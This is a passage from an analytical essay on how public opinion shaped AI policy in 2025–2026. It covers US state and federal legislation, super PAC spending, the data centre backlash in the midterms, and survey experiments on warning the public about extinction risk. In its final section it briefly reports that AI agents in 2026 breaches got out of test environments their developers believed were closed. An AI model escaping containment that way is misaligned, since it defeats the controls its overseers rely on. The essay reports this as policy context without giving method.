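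Another attempt in Congress to override state AI laws failed in December 2025. President Trump then turned to measures that didn't need a vote. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes an executive order that month which cut some states off from certain broadband funds and set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a policy statement that would treat some state laws as invalid where they conflict with federal rules. None of these measures has the force of a statute, but they may still deter states with small legal budgets from regulating AI.

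### State laws that passed in weaker form

Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. There is no sign that Californians had become keener on AI safety in the meantime, but the bill had changed. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their report favoured making companies disclose more. Wiener dropped the liability rules and compulsory testing that companies had fought hardest, and Anthropic endorsed the new bill. Polls had found that the public wanted companies to test their models, but the law instead makes companies publish their own plans for testing.

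Something similar happened in New York, where the legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it in December, and the maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million. But she signed it within days of Trump's order against state AI laws, so she was willing to defy the White House. Illinois's SB 315 adds the outside audits that both of these laws lack.

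Other states went in different directions. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although a technology trade group had asked him to veto it. Colorado passed a pioneering law in 2024, but in May 2026 its governor signed a replacement based mainly on notifying people when a company uses AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the replacement removed many safety and testing requirements. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Utah Republican legislator Doug Fiefia withdrew a bill that resembled California's SB 53 and plans to bring it back. Fiefia said states were acting because Congress had not.

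National polls show that majorities in both parties support AI rules, so opinion alone is unlikely to explain why Connecticut added a law while Colorado cut one back. The persistence of a sponsor like Wiener, the governor's attitude and the strength of the companies' objections seem to matter more. Popular support may well have encouraged Wiener to try again after a veto, but it didn't protect the parts of the bill that the industry disliked most.

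### Testing models before release

In the spring of 2026 the Trump administration had to decide how to handle models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which could find security flaws that had gone unnoticed for decades. In a May poll of Republican voters by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, 71 per cent preferred mandatory testing, 17 per cent preferred voluntary testing by companies and 12 per cent wanted models released without testing (The Hill, *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing*, 2026). AIPI's survey of voters in general had found a similar preference for required review.

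In June Trump signed an executive order that made the testing voluntary. This was closest to the option that 17 per cent of Republican voters had chosen in the poll. It was also consistent with the White House's request to Congress in March, before the debate began, for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Republican voters wanted something else, but few would have abandoned the president over an issue that ranked so low among the public's priorities.

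The polls left out many details, and someone who prefers mandatory testing in principle might still object to a particular agency or a six-month delay. A lighter form of compulsory testing would have been an obvious way to meet that concern, but the administration didn't choose one.

Congress was working on its own compromise. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On 23 July, the pair introduced a bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations to report incidents and undergo independent audits. In return, states could not add new requirements on risk transparency, audits and incident reports.

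The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). No American official has that power today. Congress had not passed the bill by early December.

### Whether the summer's incidents were a focusing event

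A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm or near miss that draws public and political attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland, the political scientist who developed the idea in the 1990s, added that the public and policymakers learn of the event at about the same time, which makes it hard for officials to play down. A standard example is the wreck of the oil tanker *Exxon Valdez*, which hit a reef in Alaska in 1989. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the wreck. Congress already had most of the ideas, and the spill made it embarrassing to block them.

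John Kingdon, another political scientist, called such moments policy windows. They tend to close quickly, and they benefit people who already have a proposal and politicians willing to back it.

The AI incidents of 2026 only partly fit this description. They were sudden, and they suggested that something worse could happen. But they produced no vivid images like those of oil-covered seabirds, and news of them came out in pieces. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach in July, but Australian officials didn't learn of the earlier Medicare breach until September.

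The breach can't have inspired the FRONTIER Act, because Obernolte and Trahan's draft was already seven weeks old when they introduced the bill, two days after OpenAI's announcement. The breach may have helped the bill gain its 11 co-sponsors. Other proposals deal more directly with what happened. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to make those who build or run AI agents liable for hacking, and Representative Josh Gottheimer's Stop Rogue AI Act would create security standards for organisations that use agents. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to oversee it. Bills like these show that members of Congress were paying attention, but passing a law is harder.

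The federal government's main response was the White House accord, which came ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement and five weeks before the midterm elections. That timing suggests that the incidents, the approaching vote or both led the White House to act sooner. Public opinion had much less influence on the accord's content, since voters had preferred compulsory review and the accord is voluntary. This fits Kingdon's idea of a policy window well, because the incidents created a demand for action and the president already had a proposal for light regulation. An accord also suits companies that would rather avoid a law, so its timing doesn't show that anyone was giving way to voters.

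State attorneys general went further, issuing subpoenas and, in California, suing OpenAI. They could act under existing consumer laws without waiting for a legislature. Most of them are elected, so suing an unpopular industry carries little political risk.

Australia offers the best evidence that a focusing event can move AI policy. Only a minority of Australians thought AI safeguards were adequate in late 2024, yet in December 2025 the government's national AI plan dropped an earlier proposal for mandatory guardrails. Since the Medicare breach, the government has changed course and plans to legislate in 2027. Public dissatisfaction came before both decisions, so the breach explains the change better than public opinion does. There is no bill yet, though, and governments have lost interest in AI bills before.

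### Money and organised pressure

The AI industry and its critics have set up super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose donors include venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, wants light federal rules. Public First, whose funders include Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei, wants stricter ones. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) compares their results.

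| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 (85%) | 10 (59%) |
| Bores primary | $8 million against him, and he lost | $15 million for him |

The industry group's higher success rate means little, because it supported many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. The New York congressional primary in June is more interesting, because Alex Bores, who had written the RAISE Act, lost even though Public First spent nearly twice as much for him as Leading the Future spent against him. Legislators elsewhere could have concluded that writing an AI safety law might end their careers. But a primary result has many causes, and two others who wrote state AI laws, Wiener and Colorado's Manny Rutinel, won seats in Congress with Public First's help.

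Public hostility to AI seems to have made the industry's political spending less useful. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that two networks funded by the AI industry put $50.7 million into primaries but only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. The Intercept's reporter attributed the low general-election spending to the public mood. In Florida, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship after declaring support for state AI rules that the group's donors opposed.

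The companies' own employees also applied pressure. Some signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July 2026. OpenAI staff had a more measurable effect on political spending after the Bores race, when their strong objections to Brockman's donations led him to drop plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million. A few thousand hard-to-replace employees may have more influence over a company than millions of people who tell pollsters they are worried.

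### Data centres and the November elections

On 3 November Democrats won both houses of Congress, and voters in dozens of towns and counties restricted data centres. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* counts 41 local measures in ten states, more than half of them in Ohio, and reports that the industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Other trackers give slightly different totals. Some of the measures banned data centres, some imposed a temporary halt, and others only advised officials to act. The binding measures that passed are clear cases of public opinion changing policy, because voters made the policy themselves.

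It is harder to say how much data centres affected voters' choice of candidates. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that 23 per cent of voters in the NBC News exit poll called them crucial to their vote for Congress, and 33 per cent called them a major factor. Yet Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) notes that only 3 per cent of voters in an October NBC poll had named AI data centres as the country's most important issue. A voter could give both answers if prices were her main concern and data centres were among her other reasons for choosing a candidate. In the earlier model of political pressure, the weight for salience could be 0.03 if a politician relied on the October poll, or 0.56 if she relied on the exit poll.

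The case that data centres won votes for Democrats rests partly on an August survey of 1,000 adults. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that 48 per cent of people who opposed local data centres planned to vote for a Democrat for the House and 25 per cent for a Republican. Some of this gap would exist even if the issue had changed nobody's vote, because 76 per cent of Democrats opposed data centres compared with 52 per cent of Republicans. In a sample with equal numbers of each, Democrats would make up 59 per cent of the opponents who belonged to either party (76 / (76 + 52)). The Democratic share among opponents who named a party for the House was higher, at 66 per cent (48 / (48 + 25)). The article reports that a link between opposing data centres and planning to vote Democratic remained after accounting for party, ideology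 and demographics, but people who dislike Trump may also have turned against data centres because he defended them.

However, *Reason*, a libertarian magazine that supports data centres, reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres by then, so the issue no longer set the candidates apart. Democrats may also have run these ads mostly in difficult races. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republican voters also opposed a local data centre, but they still mostly voted Republican.

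The Democrats' victory also had bigger causes than data centres. In an AP survey of about 80,000 voters, most named the economy or the state of democracy as the top issue, and about four in ten wanted to express opposition to Trump, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Data centres may have decided some close races, but they are unlikely to have decided control of Congress.

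Several Republicans reversed course before they knew any of this. Texas governor Greg Abbott had predicted that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing new permits for data centres. This is the clearest sign in any of these cases that public opinion moved a politician, because he had nothing to gain from the change except votes. The policy changed more slowly than the announcement suggested. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some permits, and Texas then had to shut down an automatic system. Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who called his pause one "in name only" and promised a moratorium. Democrats who took hard lines on data centres also won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*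 (2026).

The backlash against data centres is only loosely connected to the risks of AGI. When the August survey asked people to explain their views on data centres in their own words, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility bills, while 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. Local bans could slow AI development a little by making computing power scarcer, but companies can build in other states, and the bans do not make AI models safer. AI itself was also unpopular, however. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said it would do society more harm than good.

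### What has happened since the elections

The new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027, but its members have already begun to interpret the election as an instruction from voters on AI. Casar called the results an early tremor of a bigger political earthquake over AI (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*). He had proposed his ban on superintelligence two months earlier, so the election gave him another argument for a position he already held.

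Trahan, by contrast, changed her bill. On 19 November she published an outline of a new FRONTIER Act that would let states keep any law stricter than the federal one. The July version would have blocked new state duties in three areas. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. She may have wanted the stronger version all along and may no longer need Republican votes in the House. If so, voters affected AI policy mainly by changing which party was in charge, even if most of them were thinking about prices or Trump when they voted.

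The new Democratic majorities are too small to pass an AI law alone. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to proceed, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators and 290 representatives. Lau and colleagues count 259 Democratic House seats, so an override would need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. An interest group therefore needs far fewer supporters in Congress to block a federal AI law than to pass one.

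Some Republicans are interested in AI policy. One of the three chairs of the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House is a Republican, and the caucus already has more than two dozen members. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that includes protections for electricity customers from the costs of data centres. Its sponsors had introduced it in September, before the election, and it deals with electricity bills and permits, not the safety of models. Despite the voters' apparent mandate, some incoming Democratic committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take over some of their work.

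### Britain's missing bill

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. It won a large majority that July, enough to pass almost any bill it wanted. The public also supported regulation. In a survey published in 2025 by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72 per cent said that laws would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent in an earlier survey. More than two years after the election, the government had still not introduced a bill on frontier AI.

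In February 2025 *The Guardian* reported that British ministers had delayed the bill partly to stay in line with the Trump administration, and because they worried that regulation might make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Those companies could take their investment elsewhere, while voters who wanted a bill had no national election until 2029 and many other complaints. Britain's AI Security Institute may also have made the gap less obvious, because ministers can point to its tests of new models. Divided government, the usual American explanation, can't be the reason for the delay in Britain.

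### When opinion blocked, speeded or failed

| Case | What most people wanted | Salience | Who stood in the way | Sign that opinion mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Safety tests | Low | Technology and business groups, some Democrats | None |
| Moratorium, 2025 | To let states regulate | Low among voters, high among organised groups | Technology companies, House Republicans | Indirect, through a few Republican senators |
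| SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 | Safety rules | Low | Companies, until sponsors changed the bills | Sponsors persisted |
| Testing order, June 2026 | Compulsory testing | Low | The White House | None |
| Accord, September 2026 | Compulsory review | Probably rising | The White House | Timing only |
| Data centres, 2026 | None nearby | High in some places | Developers, Trump | Ballot results and reversals by Republicans |
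| Australia, 2026 | Better safeguards | Unclear | The government, until the breach | A planned law, but the breach explains it better |
| Britain, since 2024 | AI laws | Low | Ministers who wanted investment | None |

Public opinion was most effective at blocking proposals. The moratorium's opponents needed only four Republican senators, and opponents of a data centre often needed only a majority in one town. Supporters of a new federal safety law have to get it past committees, 60 senators and a president, and opponents can stop it at any of these points. A majority in favour of AI rules therefore has less effect on policy than an equally large majority against a data centre.

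Public opinion may also have sped up action when an incident or an election was near. That would explain the accord's timing, and it does explain Governor Abbott's reversal. Both responses were quick partly because they were easy to make, and Texas kept issuing permits for a while after he said it had stopped.

Governments ignored the public when a single person or a secure majority could decide, voters had no early chance to punish them, and companies cared more than voters did. These conditions applied to Newsom, Trump in June and the British government. All three could refuse stronger rules even though majorities of the public had said they wanted them, because so few people would change their vote over the issue.

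Eight cases are too few to show how much each factor matters, especially since people notice dramatic fights more than bills that die in committee. The FRONTIER Act will be a useful test in 2027 because it is a detailed bill that follows a series of incidents and an election in which AI featured prominently. If it still fails, the likely reasons will be the Senate's rules and the president's veto, and better-informed voters would not have been enough to save it.

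## What happens when the public is told more

An hour of reading or listening can change what people think about AI, at least when they are surveyed again the same day. Researchers haven't shown that it makes anyone act. They also don't seem to have tested what happens when people learn how little oversight exists, although AI safety writers often want to tell them this. People who disagree about whether to warn the public are therefore partly guessing about the effects.

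### Whether fear of extinction crowds out other worries

Critics often complain that extinction warnings distract people from the harm AI already does. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that dismissed such warnings as "fearmongering".

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three online experiments that tested this complaint with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Depending on their group, participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about existential risks, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

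The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings. The p-values are adjusted because testing many hypotheses makes some chance findings likely.

| Rating | Experiment | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | First | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | First | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
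| | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The fall of 0.42 points is the only result that suggests distraction, and it did not recur in the third experiment, which had more participants. People in that experiment thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

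These ratings can't show whether politicians or journalists get distracted. A person can rate every harm 10 out of 10, but newspapers have limited front-page space and Congress passes few laws. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding or regulators' attention. Hoes, quoted by the University of Zurich (2025), said only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

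*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also considered politics. It found the complaint that debating extinction distracts from present harms largely unsupported, because attention to those harms had held steady or grown during the debate. But interest in AI overall grew in those years, and present harms might have received even more attention without the debate about extinction.

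### What one reading or one talk can do

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked 97 Americans about AI before and after they read excerpts from three articles about its catastrophic risks. Afterwards, they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and were less confident that testing could make AI safe. The Bayes factor for the change in confidence was about 37, meaning the data were about 37 times more likely if confidence had changed than if it had not. The evidence was inconclusive on whether participants had become more worried about losing control of AI.

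The result on testing is relevant to false reassurance, because people who assume that experts test every new model will find this less comforting if they stop believing that tests work. But the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone, so some of the drop in confidence may come from the change in questions. They also compared this group's later answers only with its own earlier ones.

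Another 718 people read neutral articles about AI, half of which had been edited to describe it as though it could think and decide. This made little or no difference to their views. An article's claims about AI seem to matter more than whether it makes AI sound like a person.

A live talk can also change minds. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed a Harvard audience who had come to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, put counterarguments to him. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similar loss of human power rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their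 estimate and none lowered it, while none of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs and 2 lowered it.

This was an unusual audience. In a 2023 survey with a similar question, AI researchers gave an average of 16.2 per cent. Before the talk, 93 per cent of the Harvard group already agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. Soares, the speaker, also co-authored the study. The survey told people to assume there would be little interference from outside the companies, so their estimates don't show how much they were counting on oversight.

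Officials' views may be harder to change. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which a prompt about AI's long-term effects made no statistically significant difference to local officials' beliefs. But a survey prompt is much weaker than an evening's discussion. The public does seem to respond to details. *Understanding support for AI regulation* cites studies in which support for rules rose when people learned of specific risks, such as misuse in surveillance.

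### Hearing both sides

People in these studies mostly heard one side. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland instead gives people a briefing and the best arguments for and against a policy, which experts from each side have checked. In the summer of 2025 it asked 1,202 adults whether AI that makes important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job, should have to pass a government test before anyone can use it. Its report, *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), found that 79 per cent were in favour, about the same as the 81 per cent in a 2024 survey.

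The questionnaire, published as the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also shows how people rated each argument. These are some of them:

| Argument | Side | Found it convincing |
|---|---|---|
| Companies cut corners on safety to beat competitors | For | 84% |
| Government should prevent harm, as it does with new drugs | For | 83% |
| Tests would give federal officials too much power over AI | Against | 69% |
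| Industry moves faster and has already promised to test | Against | 64% |
| Existing laws can deal with any problems | Against | 62% |

The last two arguments amount to the claim that someone is already handling the matter. Most people found them convincing, yet most still wanted the tests. At least 41 per cent of respondents (62 + 79 − 100) found the argument about existing laws convincing and favoured the proposal anyway. These people may have thought the argument had some force without believing that existing law is adequate.

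Respondents gave their views on the proposal only after the briefing, so the survey can't show how much the briefing changed their views. The briefing also compared the tests with those for new drugs, which probably raised support for the proposal. Still, earlier polls found 72 or 73 per cent support for testing or approval without presenting objections in this way. Support for pre-release tests therefore doesn't seem to collapse when people hear the arguments against them.

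In a deliberative poll, as *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes it, researchers poll a random sample, give them balanced materials, let them talk in small groups and question competing experts, and then poll them again. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one from October 2025 about Colorado's AI law, with 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado. Researchers compared their results with those of control groups to separate the effect of deliberation from other changes. That law was about decision-making algorithms, and AGI would be a harder subject for such a poll because experts disagree about whether the danger exists at all.

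### Opinions that move with the question

In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) polled 2,444 American adults, partly to test whether other pollsters' results depended on their wording. YouGov had found 58 to 61 per cent support for a pause in some AI research. Rethink Priorities described the call for a pause more neutrally, mentioned that other technology leaders disagreed, and found 51 per cent support.

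There was a much bigger gap between two polls on whether AI would do more good than harm. Only 9 per cent of Americans expected it to in a Monmouth University poll, compared with 48 per cent in the Rethink Priorities poll. Monmouth described AI as computers that can think for themselves, which may have made people think of hostile robots, and offered fewer answer options. Rethink Priorities warned that some responses might be "pseudo-opinions", which people make up because they are asked.

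Opinions held this loosely should be easy to change with an article or a talk, and just as easy to change back. Both Hou et al. and Kestin and Soares measured people's views soon after they had read or heard about the risks. Asking the same people again a month later would show whether the change had lasted.

The same poll also provides a rough test of whether worried people underestimate how many others share their worry. Respondents guessed what share of Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years. Their average guess was 18 per cent, double the real figure of 9 per cent. This overestimate is the opposite of what researchers found with climate policy, and it counts against the idea that people hide their fear of extinction because they think they are alone. But people tend to overestimate how common rare opinions are, and the question was about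 one extreme outcome rather than worry about AI in general.

### Telling people about the oversight itself

No published experiment seems to have told people how much oversight frontier AI really has and then measured what they wanted or did. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) comes closest. It asked AI researchers and members of the public to imagine working at a technology company whose largest model they had come to believe was conscious. Support for the project differed by about one point on a five-point scale depending on whether the company had safeguards. News about safeguards can therefore change people's attitudes, but the company was fictional and participants weren't asked whether they wanted a law.

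The experiment proposed earlier would tell people only that new AI models need no official approval. A fuller version would have four groups. One would read about the danger, one about the missing approval, one about both and one about something unrelated. In the earlier model of political pressure, the two messages should help each other. For the voter who wanted oversight at level 8 when the law was at 3, correcting her mistake about the law raised the pressure from 0.2 to 0.5, and raising her salience weight from 0.1 to 0.5 raised it to 1.0. Doing both would give

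0.5 × (8 − 3) = 2.5

That is a gain of 2.3, about twice the sum of the separate gains. The model would be wrong about how the messages combine if the group that read both gained no more than that sum.

Such an experiment has to be large. Suppose that 5 per cent of people write to a politician without the facts and 8 per cent with them. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold, each group needs

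(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) / (0.08 − 0.05)² ≈ 1,055 people

But telling people the facts can correct only those who were wrong. If a fifth of the public falsely believes that approval is required, an experiment would need about 5,300 people in each group. Comparing two groups would take almost as many participants as Hoes and Gilardi recruited for all three of their experiments.

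### The argument for warning everyone

After years of technical work on alignment, MIRI shifted its strategy in 2023 towards policy and communications, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Legislators usually compromise, and MIRI (2024) expects a compromise to be too weak. It thinks they will pass a strong enough law only if they understand that superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. It also expects regulation to become more likely as more of the public calls for it, because elected officials want to please voters.

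MIRI still mainly addresses policymakers and their staff, and it leaves protests to other groups. But its reasoning supports warning the public at large if officials won't do enough without public pressure, if people don't yet know enough to apply that pressure, if speaking bluntly about extinction works better than a milder message, and if the danger is real. Critics dispute each of these premises.

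### Whether regulation would come anyway

Some people who take AGI risk seriously expected governments to act without being pushed. In late 2023 this looked reasonable, because President Biden had just signed an executive order on AI, governments had met at Bletchley Park and Congress was holding hearings. On this view, AI would improve visibly over several years, people would become more afraid of it, and governments would regulate it as they had other frightening technologies. Raising more alarm would then add little, and safety advocates would do better to make sure the rules were well designed, since legislators who don't understand a technology can easily write bad rules.

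Events since then have only partly supported this prediction. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the US federal government still relies on promises. Britain has not yet introduced its bill. But the EU and several US states have passed laws, and Australia plans one. Governments have responded as AI became more powerful, though more slowly and weakly than the optimists expected.

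Even the laws that passed are poor evidence that regulation would come without campaigning, because campaigners were warning the public and lobbying legislators throughout. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored California's SB 1047. That bill's successor left out the compulsory testing, which is the kind of compromise MIRI predicted.

The point about quality has held up better. California's definition of a critical safety incident is so narrow that it may not cover the Hugging Face breach, and public anger can't fix that. Voters might have helped to keep the compulsory tests, however, because companies had objected to the cost and the liability as well as the drafting.

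### Whether the public still needs persuading

Stein-Perlman (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, argued in *The public supports regulating AI for safety* that if the public already supports regulation, a campaign to persuade it wastes effort. In the Monmouth poll, 55 per cent of Americans favoured a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Earlier surveys and his own conversations with Uber drivers also suggested public support. He concluded that the main challenge was to help the relevant people understand the problem, find good options and act on them, rather than to make the public care.

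Later polls confirm that most Americans want regulation, but AI still ranked low among their political priorities in early 2026. Workable proposals are less scarce than when Stein-Perlman wrote. Congress now has the FRONTIER Act, but its sponsors need votes to pass it.

A warning still might not win the votes. The headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's study changed how dangerous people thought AI was, but people can think AI is dangerous without caring about it more than about food prices.

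### Whether to talk about extinction

In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares argues that campaigners who believe AI could kill everyone should say so instead of talking about jobs, deepfakes or children, which sound less strange. He gives four reasons: people notice when someone hides their real concern, officials take the subject better than campaigners expect, a law against deepfakes won't stop superintelligence, and there may not be time to lead people gradually from familiar worries to unfamiliar ones. He recalls a dinner at which some guests raised AI-assisted terrorism, and an elected official replied that he was far more worried about self-improving AI that could wipe out humanity.

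Such stories come from people who agreed to have dinner with Soares. The best evidence from ordinary Americans points the other way. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) had 1,063 people compare 18 messages about AI. In each of 15 rounds, each person saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best on average, those about children also did well, and those about extinction came last. The study also reports that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots.

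Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for the advocacy group Seismic Foundation, think people defend themselves against reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a disaster that has never happened. The explanation about death is doubtful because about 20 laboratories tried to repeat one of the central experiments behind it and found no effect, as Richard Klein and colleagues reported in 2022. The comparison of messages only ranks them against each other, so the one in last place may still persuade many people. It also didn't require participants to write a letter or sign anything.

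Campaigns about jobs might move people without getting them to contact a politician. People in the study's focus groups cared a great deal about their work, but they rarely saw a threat to it as a political matter and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

American politics since 2025 provides some evidence for both sides. Without mentioning superintelligence, children's groups helped defeat the proposed ban on state AI laws, which left California free to pass its safety law three months later. But voters who were worried about utility bills and water got restrictions on data centres, not safer AI models. Milder messages seem useful for uniting groups that dislike the same proposal for different reasons. They are much less likely to win the worldwide halt that MIRI wants, because few people would accept such a drastic measure just to stop deepfakes.

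### What alarm might do

Even a true warning can backfire, for example when worried experts contradict each other in public. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* notes that MIRI's leaders think doom is more than 90 per cent likely, far above the estimates of most other people who have studied the problem. If one group says alignment is almost hopeless and another says it is achievable, the public may decide that nobody knows and ignore both. MIRI replies that many people in other organisations agree with it in private but soften their message in public, so silence would only hide the disagreement.

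Alarm could also make AI a partisan issue. Democrats are already more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction, but majorities in both parties want AI rules, so it isn't clear that warnings have divided people. The setting in which people hear a warning may matter as much as its content. *DeliberationBench* cites research in which deliberation brought opponents closer together on complex policies, though not on issues that are mainly about identity. A campaign advertisement doesn't give people a chance to discuss the details.

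Another fear is that people will give up. Shepherd and Kay's work suggests that some people avoid information about a problem that makes them feel helpless. But in 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 127 papers on frightening messages in general and found that the messages usually changed people's attitudes, intentions or behaviour in the desired direction (d = 0.29). The messages worked better when they told people that they could do something about the danger. That is easier to tell people about smoking than about AGI, because a smoker can quit. MIRI asks its readers to talk to friends and family about the risk and to vote with it in mind, but these actions may seem small compared with the danger.

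Frightened voters may also push politicians into quick laws that fail to address the problem. That is less likely if somebody has already drafted a detailed proposal, as Obernolte and Trahan had before the July breach. Campaigners can therefore both raise alarm and improve policy, unless they are short of money or staff.

### Whether the warning is true

The most basic objection is that AGI isn't the threat campaigners describe. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a system, however intelligent, gains power over the world only when people connect it to things that matter. They expect this to happen slowly, and they expect people to keep control through ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can do. If they are right, a mass warning would give people a false and frightening picture of AGI.

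Telling the public more could also lead to harmful policies. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that restricting powerful AI to a few trusted developers would concentrate power and leave society dependent on those developers never failing. They would rather make society more resilient to attacks and accidents, whatever their source.

*Big bang, low bar* argues against dismissing the danger as unlikely. The worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. In 2021, Aschenbrenner put the risk by 2070 at only about 0.5 per cent. If the catastrophe killed 8 billion people, that risk would still mean 40 million expected deaths (0.005 × 8 billion).

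This is a good reason to investigate the danger, but a weaker reason to adopt any particular policy. Even a restriction that removed the original risk entirely would have no net benefit if it had its own 0.5 per cent chance of causing an equally bad disaster. Nobody knows either probability well, and small changes in the guesses would change whether the restriction seemed worthwhile.

The breaches of 2026 haven't settled the argument. Believers in AGI risk see an early version of the failure they fear, while sceptics see a familiar security problem. Agents got out of test environments that developers believed were closed, which suggests control may not be easy. But ordinary mistakes contributed, such as the wrong network setting at Anthropic, and people found the intrusions and began to fix the causes.

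MIRI and its critics could still both support telling people what the law requires of AI developers, because those facts are the same whether or not AGI could cause human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor also want better information about AI failures. A campaign limited to the facts about oversight would not satisfy either side.
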